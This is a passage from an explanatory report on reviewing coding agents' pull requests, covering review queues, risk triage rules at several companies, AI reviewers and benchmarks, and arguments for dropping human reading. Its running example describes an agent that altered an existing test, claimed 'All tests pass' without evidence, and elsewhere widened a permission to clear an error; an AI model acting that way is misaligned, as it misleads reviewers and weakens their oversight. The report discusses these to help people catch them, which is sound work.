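Operators running several agents have a second queue of unfinished sessions that need an answer or a correction. They manage it partly by choosing when to get involved. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work, and continue through verification. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones to constant interruption, and another two wanted to hear only about risky or unexpected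 events. Thirteen of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

Check-ins at milestones save time if the milestones are well chosen. In the customer import, the useful time to check in would have been when the uniqueness rule failed. To catch such moments, an operator could tell the agent to stop whenever it abandons an approach, but it would then also stop for many trivial changes of approach.

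Developers also delegate some of the supervision to agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they delegated review most extensively. Some looked at a change only after several rounds of agent review had cleared the obvious mistakes and failed checks, which left them with fewer but harder decisions. However, explaining a small change to an agent could take more effort than making it.

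People who delegate most of their coding may need longer to judge the result. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which agents helped developers complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. When the developers later had to extend that code without the agent, most of the advantage disappeared. The paper also cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues, in which one developer's weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 37.5 hours to read 15,000 lines.

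Switching between changes uses up more of the day. A reviewer who returns to a half-read change has to remember what it was for, which parts they had checked and what had worried them. Nobody seems to have measured how long this takes with agents' work, but even a small cost matters when there is little spare time. Suppose each interruption adds 10 minutes to a one-hour review, and six changes arrive per day:

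| Interruptions per review | Time per review | Capacity per day | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 8 | 0.5 days |
| One | 70 minutes | 6.9 | 1.2 days |
| Two | 80 minutes | 6 | Keeps growing |

A reviewer who also runs agents may get many such interruptions, because any agent can stop with a question while the reviewer is reading a change. Letting the agents wait until the current review is finished wastes some agent time but protects the reviewer's time, which is scarcer.

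### Changing the flow of work

A team whose reviewers can't keep up can add AI reviewers or sort changes by risk. It can also change how work reaches the reviewers, and the simplest way to do that is to limit the number of open changes. In any steady queue, the average time a change spends there is the number of open changes divided by the number finished per day. If a team allows five open changes and finishes about seven a day, the average is short:

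5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.7 days

A limit makes tasks wait on a list before an agent starts them, rather than as finished pull requests afterwards. This doesn't speed up review, but it helps because a finished change gets stale as colleagues merge other work, its test results go out of date, and the operator forgets the details. If the sales team mentions that business customers share e-mail addresses, one sentence is enough to correct a task that hasn't started, while an open pull request needs another session and another review.

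Agents also make it less useful to start work early. When a person needed a week to write a change, a stock of finished changes ensured that reviewers always had something to do. If an agent needs an hour, a stock of two or three is usually enough.

The limit works best when it applies to each operator separately. Someone who submits a tenth pull request gets the credit if it merges, while a colleague spends the hour reviewing it. With a limit of three open pull requests, an operator would have to get one merged or withdraw one before starting a fourth, which gives them a reason to help clear the queue by reviewing other people's changes. The case for such limits rests more on arithmetic and experience with other kinds of work than on trials with coding agents. A limit could also backfire if operators respond by putting several tasks into one pull request.

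Smaller pull requests are easier to understand, but splitting a change doesn't always shorten the queue. Suppose a team splits each one-hour change into two half-hour ones. If 12 halves arrive per day and reviewers can handle 16, each half takes a quarter of a day on average to get through review. But if a reviewer needs five extra minutes to get oriented in each half, capacity drops to 13.7 halves per day and the average rises to almost 0.6 days, slightly worse than before the split. Splitting is therefore most useful when the parts need different knowledge or can be judged separately. For the customer import, one pull request could clean up the old duplicates, and someone who knows the customers should check it. Another could add the uniqueness rule, which is a very short diff once the table is clean.

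Reviewers can save time by grouping changes to the same part of the system. If six changes are split evenly among three subsystems and it takes 10 minutes to get back into each subsystem, a reviewer who takes them in order of arrival can spend an hour getting reoriented, compared with half an hour when reviewing them in pairs. Grouping can also expose conflicts between changes that work separately, such as the customer import and the colleague's change that allows customers without an e-mail address. However, some changes have to wait for the rest of their group, so urgent fixes should go ahead alone.

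The operator can also check the change before anyone else sees the pull request. This follows Willison's rule against giving colleagues unreviewed agent code, and it means reviewers send back fewer changes. In the earlier example, one review in five ended in a request for revisions, and a change spent an average of 2.5 days in the queue. If operators caught half of the problems that led to those requests, the average would fall to about 0.8 days.

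For the customer import, the operator could check in ten minutes which tests the agent ran, why it changed the old test and whether "same e-mail address" is what the company means by a duplicate. The reviewer would need longer and would have to ask about the definition of a duplicate anyway. The operator might still miss the race condition, so the operator's check doesn't replace the independent review. An operator who starts eight sessions a day and spends half an hour checking each result spends four hours a day on checking, and may decide to start fewer sessions.

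## Choosing how deeply to review each change

An operator who starts fewer sessions leaves reviewers more time for each change, but giving every change the same time would waste much of it. A reviewer who spends half an hour on a corrected spelling mistake has less time for a change to the login system. A team that never decides which changes can get less attention may end up merging some without review. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, showing that merges with no review rose 31.3% as teams adopted more AI, although nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

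Review depth is how much of a change and its record a person examines before deciding. Five levels cover most of the choices, and each includes the ones above it.

| Depth | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks only | Failed builds, failed tests, formatting errors | Anything without a check, including a feature nobody wanted |
| Report and evidence | The wrong task, unsupported claims, outdated test results | Faults the agent didn't notice or mention |
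| Risky parts of the diff | Weakened tests, wider permissions, mistakes in the chosen lines | Faults in parts that looked harmless |
| The whole diff | Needless edits, duplicated code, faults visible in the changed lines | Places the agent should have changed and didn't |
| The diff, the session record and a run of the program | Abandoned approaches, checks the agent never ran, faults in the situations the reviewer tries | Situations nobody thinks of |

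With automated checks only, the customer import merges if the rest of the project's tests pass. A reviewer who reads the report would notice that it gives no evidence for "All tests pass." A reviewer who reads the risky parts of the diff would see the altered test, and one who reads the whole diff might think of the race condition. The reviewer would find the old duplicates in the customer table only by reading the session record or running the import on real data.

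### When a deeper review pays for itself

A review is worth its time if, on average, it saves more than it costs:

chance of a defect × share of defects the review catches × loss from a defect > cost of the review

The loss is the extra cost of discovering the defect after the merge instead of before, including harm to customers, converted into minutes of work. If a change has a 10% chance of a defect, the review catches half of such defects, and a missed one costs 600 minutes, the review saves 30 minutes on average:

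10% × 50% × 600 = 30 minutes

2% × 50% × 600 = 6 minutes

2% × 50% × 6,000 = 60 minutes

A 20-minute review would be worthwhile for the first and third changes but a waste of time for the second. The third change is much less likely than the first to contain a defect, but it is worth up to twice as much review time because a mistake would do ten times as much damage.

A reviewer can use the same calculation to choose between levels of review. The times and shares in this table are invented. The last three columns give the average minutes saved after subtracting the reviewer's time.

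| Depth | Reviewer's time | Defects caught | 10% chance, 600-minute loss | 2% chance, 600-minute loss | 2% chance, 6,000-minute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks only | 0 | 0% | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Report and evidence | 5 | 15% | 4 | −3 | 13 |
| Risky parts of the diff | 15 | 35% | **6** | −11 | 27 |
| The whole diff | 30 | 50% | 0 | −24 | **30** |
| Diff, record and run | 75 | 75% | −30 | −66 | 15 |

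The best level of review differs in each case. For the first change, the reviewer should stop after the risky parts, because reading the rest takes 15 more minutes and saves only nine. If other changes are waiting in a queue, each minute of review delays them too, so a review that saves barely more time than it takes isn't worth doing.

### Why the inputs are hard to estimate

A team can estimate the chance of a defect from how often similar changes later needed to be reverted or repaired. But those counts include only defects that somebody noticed, and they may be out of date once the team switches to a new model.

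The share of defects that a review catches is harder to measure, because reviewers don't know what they missed. A team could estimate it by planting defects in practice changes and counting how many its reviewers find, though planted defects may be easier to spot than real ones.

Rare disasters make the loss hard to estimate. Suppose that 99 defects out of 100 cost an hour each and one costs 60,000 minutes:

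(99 × 60 + 60,000) ÷ 100 ≈ 659 minutes

A team that has seen only the ordinary defects would guess 60 minutes and review far too lightly. Osmani's three questions can help with a rough estimate: what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. The last question also covers a benefit the formula leaves out, which is that a colleague who has read the code can repair it later.

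These estimates can be rough. A team that can tell a 600-minute loss from a 6,000-minute one will usually choose a sensible level of review.

### Why the agent's own risk label is weak evidence

An agent's own rating of low risk is a poor reason to review a change less closely, because the agent can't account for problems it didn't notice. The agent that wrote the customer import never considered two simultaneous imports, so if it had added "Risk: low" to its report, that estimate would have left them out too. A reviewer who relied on such labels would look least closely at the changes the agent had misunderstood. A label of "high" is still worth heeding, like any other bad news from an agent.

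People also have a motive to choose the low-risk label. At Ona, a company that sells coding agents, engineers may not classify their own changes as low-risk. An automated check classifies the changes instead, which removes the temptation to game the system (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*).

Using a separate classifier avoids the conflict of interest in having the agent rate its own change, but the classifier's input may still be limited to what the agent wrote. The web-hosting company Vercel has a language model read each pull request's diff, title and description and label it "high" or "low". According to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the model must quote lines from the diff before it chooses a label, and it defaults to "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. Quoting ties the label to the code, but the customer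 import is dangerous because a uniqueness rule is missing, and no line of the diff shows that.

### Published triage rules

Triage sorts changes into risk tiers, each with its own review depth. Several companies have published their triage rules, and most of these companies let an AI reviewer approve changes in the lowest tier without human review.

Ona's rules are the easiest to apply. A change counts as low-risk only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and touches none of six sensitive areas: protobuf files (which define data formats), database migrations, infrastructure and CI settings, login and permission logic, audit logs, and monitoring. A person reviews all other changes, as well as any change in which the AI reviewer finds something that needs human attention.

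Vercel's "high" tier covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Pull requests with 100 or more changed files go to a person whatever the classifier's label, and so do changes to protected folders. Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards "high" because a false "high" causes one unnecessary review, while a false "low" lets risky code through. It still labels 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes "low".

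Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, ignores the size of a change unless it reaches about 10,000 lines. It doesn't ask its AI reviewers to judge changes that large. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) contrasts a 12-line change that can lock a huge database table with 3,000 lines of harmless code regenerated by a tool. People at Rewind went through each repository and listed the paths that always need a human reviewer. Ordinary code applies those lists, so a model can't override them.

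Meta combines rules with a statistical score. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. They give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents:

Flagged changes: 60% ÷ 10% = 6 times the average incident rate

Other changes: 40% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.44 times the average incident rate

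A flagged change would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the others, but four in ten incidents would still come from unflagged changes. Meta therefore adds other checks. By default, only the safest-scoring 5% of human-written changes can merge before review, and some of those then need no human review at all. The limit rises to the safest 50% for automated tasks, such as deleting unused code, that have gone 60 days without an incident and had few reverts.

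Teams can also use simpler rules based on the type of change. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) proposes merging routine dependency updates automatically if their checks pass, spot-checking refactoring, and saving deep review for changes that alter behaviour, touch shared interfaces or are hard to undo. Danjou's company, Mergify, sells merge automation.

Any published limit gives people a reason to stay just under it. VirtusLab's *Policy-based merge rules* reports that the retailer Zalando based its risk rules on its own past incidents and automatically approves the 33% of pull requests that its classifier labels low-risk. Zalando's engineers learned to game the classifier by splitting their pull requests, according to VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval*. A team can make this harder by assessing related pull requests together.

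### What the companies' results show

At Vercel, 671 low-risk changes merged without review, and none was reverted. People reviewed another 513 low-risk changes, of which two were reverted, a difference small enough to be chance. At Meta, changes that went through the automated process had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate.

Meta's comparison provides little evidence about the quality of the automated review, because the process picks out the safest changes, which would cause fewer incidents even without review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written server code and 5.39% for human-written code, but this compares authors, who may have worked on very different tasks, rather than depths of review. Stark's results for Ona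 cover speed but not revert or incident rates.

Vercel's figures are better evidence, because the same classifier rated both groups low-risk. But engineers could ask for a review whenever they had doubts, so the reviewed group may have contained the harder changes. Even when the right change is chosen for human review, the reviewer can miss the fault. The one change that caused an incident during Vercel's trial had been labelled "high" risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

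Revert rates also miss faults that don't cause obvious problems. Vercel calculates from its 671 merges with no reverts that the true revert rate is probably below 0.6%. But if only one bad change in ten is reverted, almost 6% of the changes could be bad.

### Auditing the changes that got a light review

A team can look for quiet faults by picking some lightly reviewed changes at random after they merge and examining them at the deepest level. If 5% of those changes are bad and the audit recognises every bad one, the chance of finding at least one is:

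20 audits: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

59 audits: 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

Twenty clean audits are weak reassurance, since a team with 5% bad changes would get that result more than a third of the time. Fifty-nine clean audits make a rate of 5% or more unlikely, though the rate could still be 2%. If auditors recognise only half of the bad changes they review, the chance of finding at least one when 5% are bad drops to 40% with 20 audits and 78% with 59, and the team needs 119 audits to reach 95%.

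At 75 minutes each, 59 audits take about nine working days in total, which the team can spread over three months at roughly one audit per working day. That is a lot of time, but it gives the team its own estimate of the chance of a defect, which it needs to apply the cost rule. If an audit finds a bad change, the team can check other changes of the same type and move that type to a deeper level of review.

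The changes chosen for human review have to be a random sample. Vercel's engineers voluntarily reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, but they may have picked the ones that interested or worried them. North reports that people agreed with about 99% of the AI reviewer's approvals when they also reviewed the change. Those changes weren't chosen at random either, and people may look less carefully when they can see an approval. Rewind also plans to read a sample of its AI reviewer's comments every quarter. This can reveal bad comments but is a poor way to find faults the AI reviewer missed, because it wrote no comments about them.

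### A workflow that reviewers helped design

After using triage to decide how much attention a whole change gets, a reviewer also has to divide that attention within the change. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with 17 practitioners who had reviewed AI-written changes to several files. In the first workshop, the participants listed 64 difficulties, grouped them and voted on which were dangerous. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes. One complaint was that agents present all their code with the same confidence, so reviewers feel they have to check every line equally carefully.

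Seven of the participants returned to sketch a better tool, and their sketches led to a workflow with three levels:

1. An overview shows the structure of the change and explains the reasons for it. One sketch also showed how much text the model had generated for each part, as a hint that it had neglected some parts or overcomplicated others.
2. A file view marks risky files and lines. It treats code that people have rarely changed as riskier, and a second AI system marks possible problems in red or yellow.
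3. A snippet view divides the change into "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that can be applied together without breaking the build or the tests.

The third level would help with the customer import. The new import code breaks the old test, so the code and the altered test belong in one chunk, where the reviewer would see them side by side. In an ordinary diff, they could be several files apart.

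Heander and colleagues built a prototype and surveyed practitioners about it. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models, which left 43. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the overview 3.50, the file view 3.69 and the snippet view 3.91. 63% expected to spend less effort on review than with their current tools, and 52% expected to spend less on judging whether to trust the code.

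The respondents watched an animated demonstration of the tool but did not review any code with it, and 35% had taken part in the earlier workshops. The survey is therefore evidence that practitioners like the idea, but not that the tool helps them find more defects. The researchers also did not test whether rarely changed lines are riskier. Their emphasis on trust was partly their own choice, because they set aside the most common complaint, broken code, as a problem to solve while the agent is writing.

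Five respondents wanted to move freely between the views. That seems sensible, because a reviewer who sees a changed test in the overview should be able to go straight to it.

### Four hard cases

The published rules lead to different answers for some changes. This table shows the results of three of them for four cases, with two versions of the customer import.

| Change | Ona | Vercel | Rewind |
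|---|---|---|---|
| One line that widens a permission | Person | Person | Person |
| A rename in 400 files (3,000 lines) | Person | Person | Possibly AI alone |
| An index on a huge database table | Person | Probably a person | Person |
| Customer import, agent's version | Possibly AI alone | Probably a person | Depends on what the AI reviewers find |
| Customer import, uniqueness rule | Person | Probably a person | Probably a person |

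Even a one-line permission change can deserve up to an hour of review. Suppose a reporting service may read only one folder, `reports/*`, and an agent changes the permission to `*`. The service can now read every customer's files, but all the tests pass because a wider permission rarely makes a test fail. If the change has a 2% chance of a defect, review would catch half of such defects, and a missed defect would lose 6,000 minutes, then review saves an expected 60 minutes (0.02 × 0.5 × 6,000). The reviewer can read the line in seconds and use most of the hour to find out who can use the service and try to open a file that should be off limits. If the session record shows an "access denied" error just before the edit, the reviewer can ask for a narrower permission that also fixes the error.

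**A large mechanical rename.** If an agent renames `getUser` to `getCustomer` in 400 files, few people could read every edit attentively. It is faster to run an editor's rename command on the old revision, compare the result with the agent's branch, and read only the differences, where an unrelated edit would stand out. Meta similarly vets a fixed program once and lets its changes skip individual AI review, but puts each change written by a language model through the checks. Keleher's *How I Review LLM-generated Code* points out that a diff doesn't show the places the model failed to update, so the reviewer should also search the whole project for the old name. It might survive in a settings file or in another repository.

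A **database migration** changes a database's structure or contents. North's 12-line example adds an index, which speeds up searches, to a table with 50 million rows. Building the index may lock the table and take the product down. A test on a table with 20 rows finishes too quickly to show this problem, so someone should time the migration on a copy of realistic size. If the migration deletes data, reverting the code won't bring the data back, so the reviewer should ask for a backup that somebody has tried restoring. VirtusLab's example policy requires two approvals for a migration, one from a database administrator.

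**The customer import.** The agent's version would count as low-risk under Ona's criteria because it is short and avoids the sensitive areas. The safer fix, the uniqueness rule, would need a migration and so would have to wait for a person. The agent's weaker fix could go through in minutes, which would give an operator in a hurry a reason to prefer it. The criteria alone would not catch the race condition, though Ona's AI reviewer might notice it and escalate the change.

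Danjou's rule works better here because the import changes behaviour and so gets a deep review. Weighing review time against expected loss gives the same answer if the risk is high enough. With a 30% chance of a defect and a 600-minute loss, reading the whole diff saves a net 60 minutes, with or without the session record and a run. If the new code could also turn away business customers who share an e-mail address, the loss is probably larger and the deepest review is the better choice. For a company where one clerk imports one file a week, the loss might be an hour, and even five minutes with the report would take more time than it saves.

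### When to open the session record

Reviewers can start with the report, then review the change more deeply if something in the report or the diff doesn't fit.

| Signal | What to look for in the session record |
|---|---|
| The agent changed, skipped or deleted an existing test | Whether the test failed first, and why the agent changed it |
| The report claims more than the attached evidence supports | The exact test command and its output |
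| The change widens a permission, switches off a check or hides an error | The command that failed just before the edit |
| The obvious solution is missing | An attempt at it that the agent abandoned |
| The diff touches files unrelated to the task | What led the agent to those files |
| The agent worked for hours on a very small diff | Failed approaches and what they revealed |
| The task involved live data or outside services | Commands whose effects don't appear in the diff |
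| The operator can't explain an important part | The step where the agent chose that approach |

One of these signals usually justifies looking up the relevant passage in the log, but not reading the entire log. Several together justify reading the full log and running the program. If there is no log, the reviewer can ask the operator to reproduce the missing evidence, or refuse the change until someone does.

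The customer import has at least three of these signals: the altered test, the unsupported "All tests pass" and the missing uniqueness rule. A reviewer could notice all three within a few minutes and find the failed command in the ten-line record a minute or so later. With only the raw log, finding that command could take so long that a busy reviewer wouldn't try.

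## AI reviewers and the case for dropping human reading

A reviewer who is too busy to search a raw log may not have time to read a long diff either, so many teams first have an AI reviewer examine the pull request and comment on it or approve it. GitHub's AI reviewer had completed over 60 million reviews by June 2026, according to Osmani, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub involved an agent.

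### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer starts from the diff and the pull request's description, and can usually open other files. Copilot's reviewer analyses the whole repository for context, according to GitHub's *Code review*. This helps it find faults that the diff doesn't show, such as an unchanged file that depends on something the agent removed.

Several agents usually share the search for bugs. For changes to Claude Code, Anthropic has some agents search in parallel and others vote on each finding. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post by the Claude Code team, a finding becomes a comment only if enough agents agree, and the system drops remarks only about style or tidying. It ranks the rest by severity and labels each one "Important", "Nit" (a small flaw) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that predates the change).

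GitHub offers three versions of its reviewer. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives GitHub's own measurements of them.

| Version | Reviewers | How it filters findings | Issues caught (estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | By vote | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer checks them | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
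| Max | 8, across three models | Another AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

A vote removes real faults along with false alarms. Suppose each of four reviewers independently has a 40% chance of noticing a certain bug and a 10% chance of raising a certain false alarm:

| | One reviewer is enough | At least two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The real bug becomes a comment | 87% | 52% |
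| The false alarm becomes a comment | 34% | 5% |

Requiring at least two of the four reviewers to flag a bug removes most false alarms, but it also discards 40% of the real bugs that at least one reviewer flagged. If only one reviewer flagged the race condition in the customer import, that bug would be discarded.

A checking agent can look for evidence instead of counting votes. In GitHub's example, one reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled that case, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning.

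The person deciding on the merge now has a second short account to judge besides the agent's report. Some comments are easy to check. "Two imports at once can both add Ana", for example, describes a situation the person can try. A review without comments is harder to interpret. If 300 of 1,000 changes contain one fault each and the AI reviewer finds 61% of them, 117 faulty changes come back without a comment:

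117 ÷ (117 + 700) ≈ 14%

A clean review would lower the risk from 30% to 14%, which is useful but not enough for a change that could do serious damage. The calculation assumes no false alarms on the 700 good changes. If there were some false alarms, fewer good changes would come back clean, and the risk after a clean review would be higher than 14%.

### What the makers let their reviewers decide

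When Anthropic launched its AI reviewer, the company was running it on nearly every internal pull request, and the share of pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic did not let the reviewer approve any pull requests, and *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call".

By October 2026, the Claude Code team no longer required that human call for every change. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes the team's goal as the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. Claude writes about 90% of the code. According to @IT, a classifier sorts each change into one of three risk tiers:

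| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second classifier can still flag a pull request for human review when the tier doesn't require it, and some parts of the code always need human review. Any finding from the AI reviewer blocks the merge until a fix or a written reason resolves it. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author.

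Anthropic's advice to customers is more conservative. In its *AI in the PR review loop*, the AI reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a pull request on their own, and a code owner still has to approve it. GitHub has gone further by allowing Copilot's approvals to count towards the number a repository requires, as Manji (2026) notes in *Who Approved This?*. Osmani has Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex sort the incoming pull requests on his open-source projects, but he makes the decision himself.

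Other companies have the AI approve easy changes. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports a median of 33 minutes for changes approved by AI at Customer.io, compared with 3.5 hours before AI review was introduced. But the AI approves only the simpler changes, and the high-risk ones it sends to people take about a day, so the two medians cover different mixes of changes. Vercel includes changes to tests among the low-risk changes that can merge without human review. That seems too lenient, since weakening a test is one of the easiest ways for an agent to make bad code pass.

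The Claude Code team has encouraging results. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that needed a revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would still have been more reverts in total:

2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many

The team also usually releases new behaviour behind a switch, first to Anthropic's own employees. Engineers can turn off faulty behaviour without reverting the change, so the revert rate leaves out some bad merges. Partly for this reason, the team also tracks incidents. Its models and tests may have improved over those months too, so the lower revert rate is weak evidence that less human reading did no harm.

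Switches and quick rollbacks are an alternative to careful reading when damage is easy to undo. They would help less with the customer import. Turning off the new code would stop it from skipping people who share an office address, but it wouldn't add the customers it had already skipped.

### ReviewBench and other measurements

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents GitHub's benchmark for AI reviewers, which has the same name as a different benchmark from LangChain. In GitHub's benchmark, every agent reviews the same 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. GitHub included a smaller share of tiny changes than its website normally receives, because they leave little to review.

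According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub made the benchmark's answer key by collecting possible faults from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merging the duplicates, and assessing each fault by the same criteria. The benchmark scores AI reviewers on precision and recall, the measures Yang and colleagues used for FaithDetector.

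Suppose the key lists ten faults and an agent makes eight comments. Five match the key, two describe real faults that the key lacks, and one is wrong.

| | Grounded score (only faults in the key count) | Augmented score (other valid faults count too) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% |
| Recall | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% | 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 58% |

The augmented recall here assumes that the two new faults also join the total. An AI judge decides whether such faults are valid. GitHub compares agents mainly by grounded recall, but users of the leaderboard can also combine precision and recall with weights of their own:

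Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the agent in the example gets a grounded score of 56%. With β = 2, recall counts for more, and the score drops to 52%. A team that worries most about missed faults would choose the higher β.

The benchmark can't measure recall for faults that nobody noticed while GitHub was building the key. If a set of changes contains 100 faults and the key lists 80, an agent that finds 48 of those scores 60% recall, but its true recall is 48% if it misses the other 20. AI models helped find the faults for the key, and an AI judge assesses any faults an agent reports that aren't in it, so missing a fault that most models overlook is the least likely to lower an agent's score.

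GitHub also tests its reviewer on users' pull requests. In one test, combining several runs into a single review raised the share of comments that prompted a code change by 8% and recall by 13.6%, compared with a single reviewer. An AI model judged which comments had prompted a change. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* points out that whether developers act on a tool's comments doesn't show how many defects the tool missed. In the customer import, a fix to a badly named variable would count as a success even if the race condition stayed in the code.

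Rates of correct comments are also hard to compare. GitHub found that 75% of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, while Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. Anthropic's reviewer may well be more precise, since a review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. But Anthropic's figure also stays low when engineers ignore wrong findings without marking them. Few engineers would mark every wrong finding on large changes, since the reviewer left an average of 7.5 findings on each change of more than 1,000 lines that it flagged.

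An AI reviewer's score can depend more on who runs the test than on which tool is tested. DeepSource, which sells an AI reviewer, reports in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* that Greptile, which also sells one, measured its own recall at 82%, while a rival, Augment, measured Greptile's at 45% on the same repositories. *Code Review Bench* (Zverianskii, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an outside benchmark by the company Martian, had tools review 50 pull requests and also tracked live ones. CodeRabbit led the benchmark in March 2026 with an F1 score of 51.2%, according to its own announcement, *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得* (Nakatsugawa, 2026). Newer tools may do better, but that score is far below what a reviewer would get if it found nearly everything and was nearly always right.

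### When two checks miss the same faults

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. If two checks each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, few faults get past both:

30% × 30% = 9%

But suppose the second check misses 80% of the faults that the first one missed:

30% × 80% = 24%

The second check now catches only six more faults in every hundred, instead of 21. A team that assumed the checks were independent would expect about one fault in 11 to escape, but almost one in four does.

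Models are likely to share some blind spots because they learn from similar data, and a model reviewing its own code has the same training it had when it wrote the code. A fresh session removes the influence of its earlier reasoning, but not the influence of its training. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes GitHub's response, a feature called Rubber Duck that has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review a Claude model's work. On a benchmark of programming tasks, adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus.

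In one project, Rubber Duck found that three files still read a stored value that the new code had stopped writing. Sonnet had no second reviewer in the comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model rather than from having any second review.

GitHub's later experiment with two models is better evidence. With $3 to spend on each review, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup using one model. Two fully independent reviewers could have reached the higher figure if each had caught only 42%:

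1 − 0.58² ≈ 66%

Each model alone probably catches more than that, even on half the budget. So the two seem to miss many of the same bugs, perhaps because those bugs are hard for any reviewer. Mixing models helps, but much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

Reviewers can also share a blind spot because they all lack the same fact. In the customer import, the agent could assume in both its code and its test that each e-mail address belongs to one customer, and every AI reviewer could assume the same, because nothing in the repository indicates otherwise. A model from another company would also lack this fact, but someone in sales could supply it in one sentence. Manji surveyed two engineers at his startup who review agents' changes, and both said that their review mattered when they checked a change against something outside the diff.

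### The argument for dropping human reading

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper with no new data, argues that human review is no longer necessary for most changes. Monperrus thinks agents can serve every established goal of review, including finding defects, enforcing standards, and keeping the team informed about its code. He would have an independent agent review each agent's code and reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person. The case for this rests on four claims: people can't read code fast enough, they find few defects, specifications and tests can replace much of their judgement, and agents inspect code better than they do.

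The first claim is the most convincing. The number of changes merged per day into Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 625 people all day:

30,000 × 10 minutes = 5,000 hours

Monperrus adds that reviewers who fall behind start to approve whatever looks right, so their approval no longer gives real assurance. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI that fit this account, in which the median length of a review rose 441.5% among teams that adopted more AI.

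But the volume of code to review is partly a team's choice. Osmani also cites GitClear, which found that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but are only about 12% more productive than they were a year earlier. A team could avoid some of that code by using the limits on open pull requests discussed earlier. If people can read only one change in 20, it makes more sense to read the riskiest changes and a random sample than to stop reading.

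### Whether reading finds defects

Monperrus has good sources for the second claim. He cites Bacchelli and Bird, whose study of Microsoft found that review comments mostly concern style, small improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", by which they meant deep faults in a program's logic.

Both studies are more than ten years old and examined human-written code. METR's maintainers did find that some ag-written patches failed at their core function even though they had passed tests. Review comments also don't show what a review prevents, because an author who expects a colleague to read the code may be more careful. Reviewers' questions about intent can also be valuable, as they would be for the customer import.

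This claim also weakens Monperrus's case for agents. He cites research that found AI review comments to be as good as those of trained human reviewers. If those reviewers rarely find deep faults, a comparable agent wouldn't find many either. To justify replacing them, Monperrus would need to show that agents cost less or review better.

### Specifications and tests as a substitute

If a team could state in advance everything a change must do, nobody would have to read the code to check that it did. The Bun port came close, because more than 60,000 tests existed before the agents started. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends tests that serve as a specification and constraints that make wrong behaviour impossible. The uniqueness rule is a good example of such a constraint, because it works however badly an agent writes the import code.

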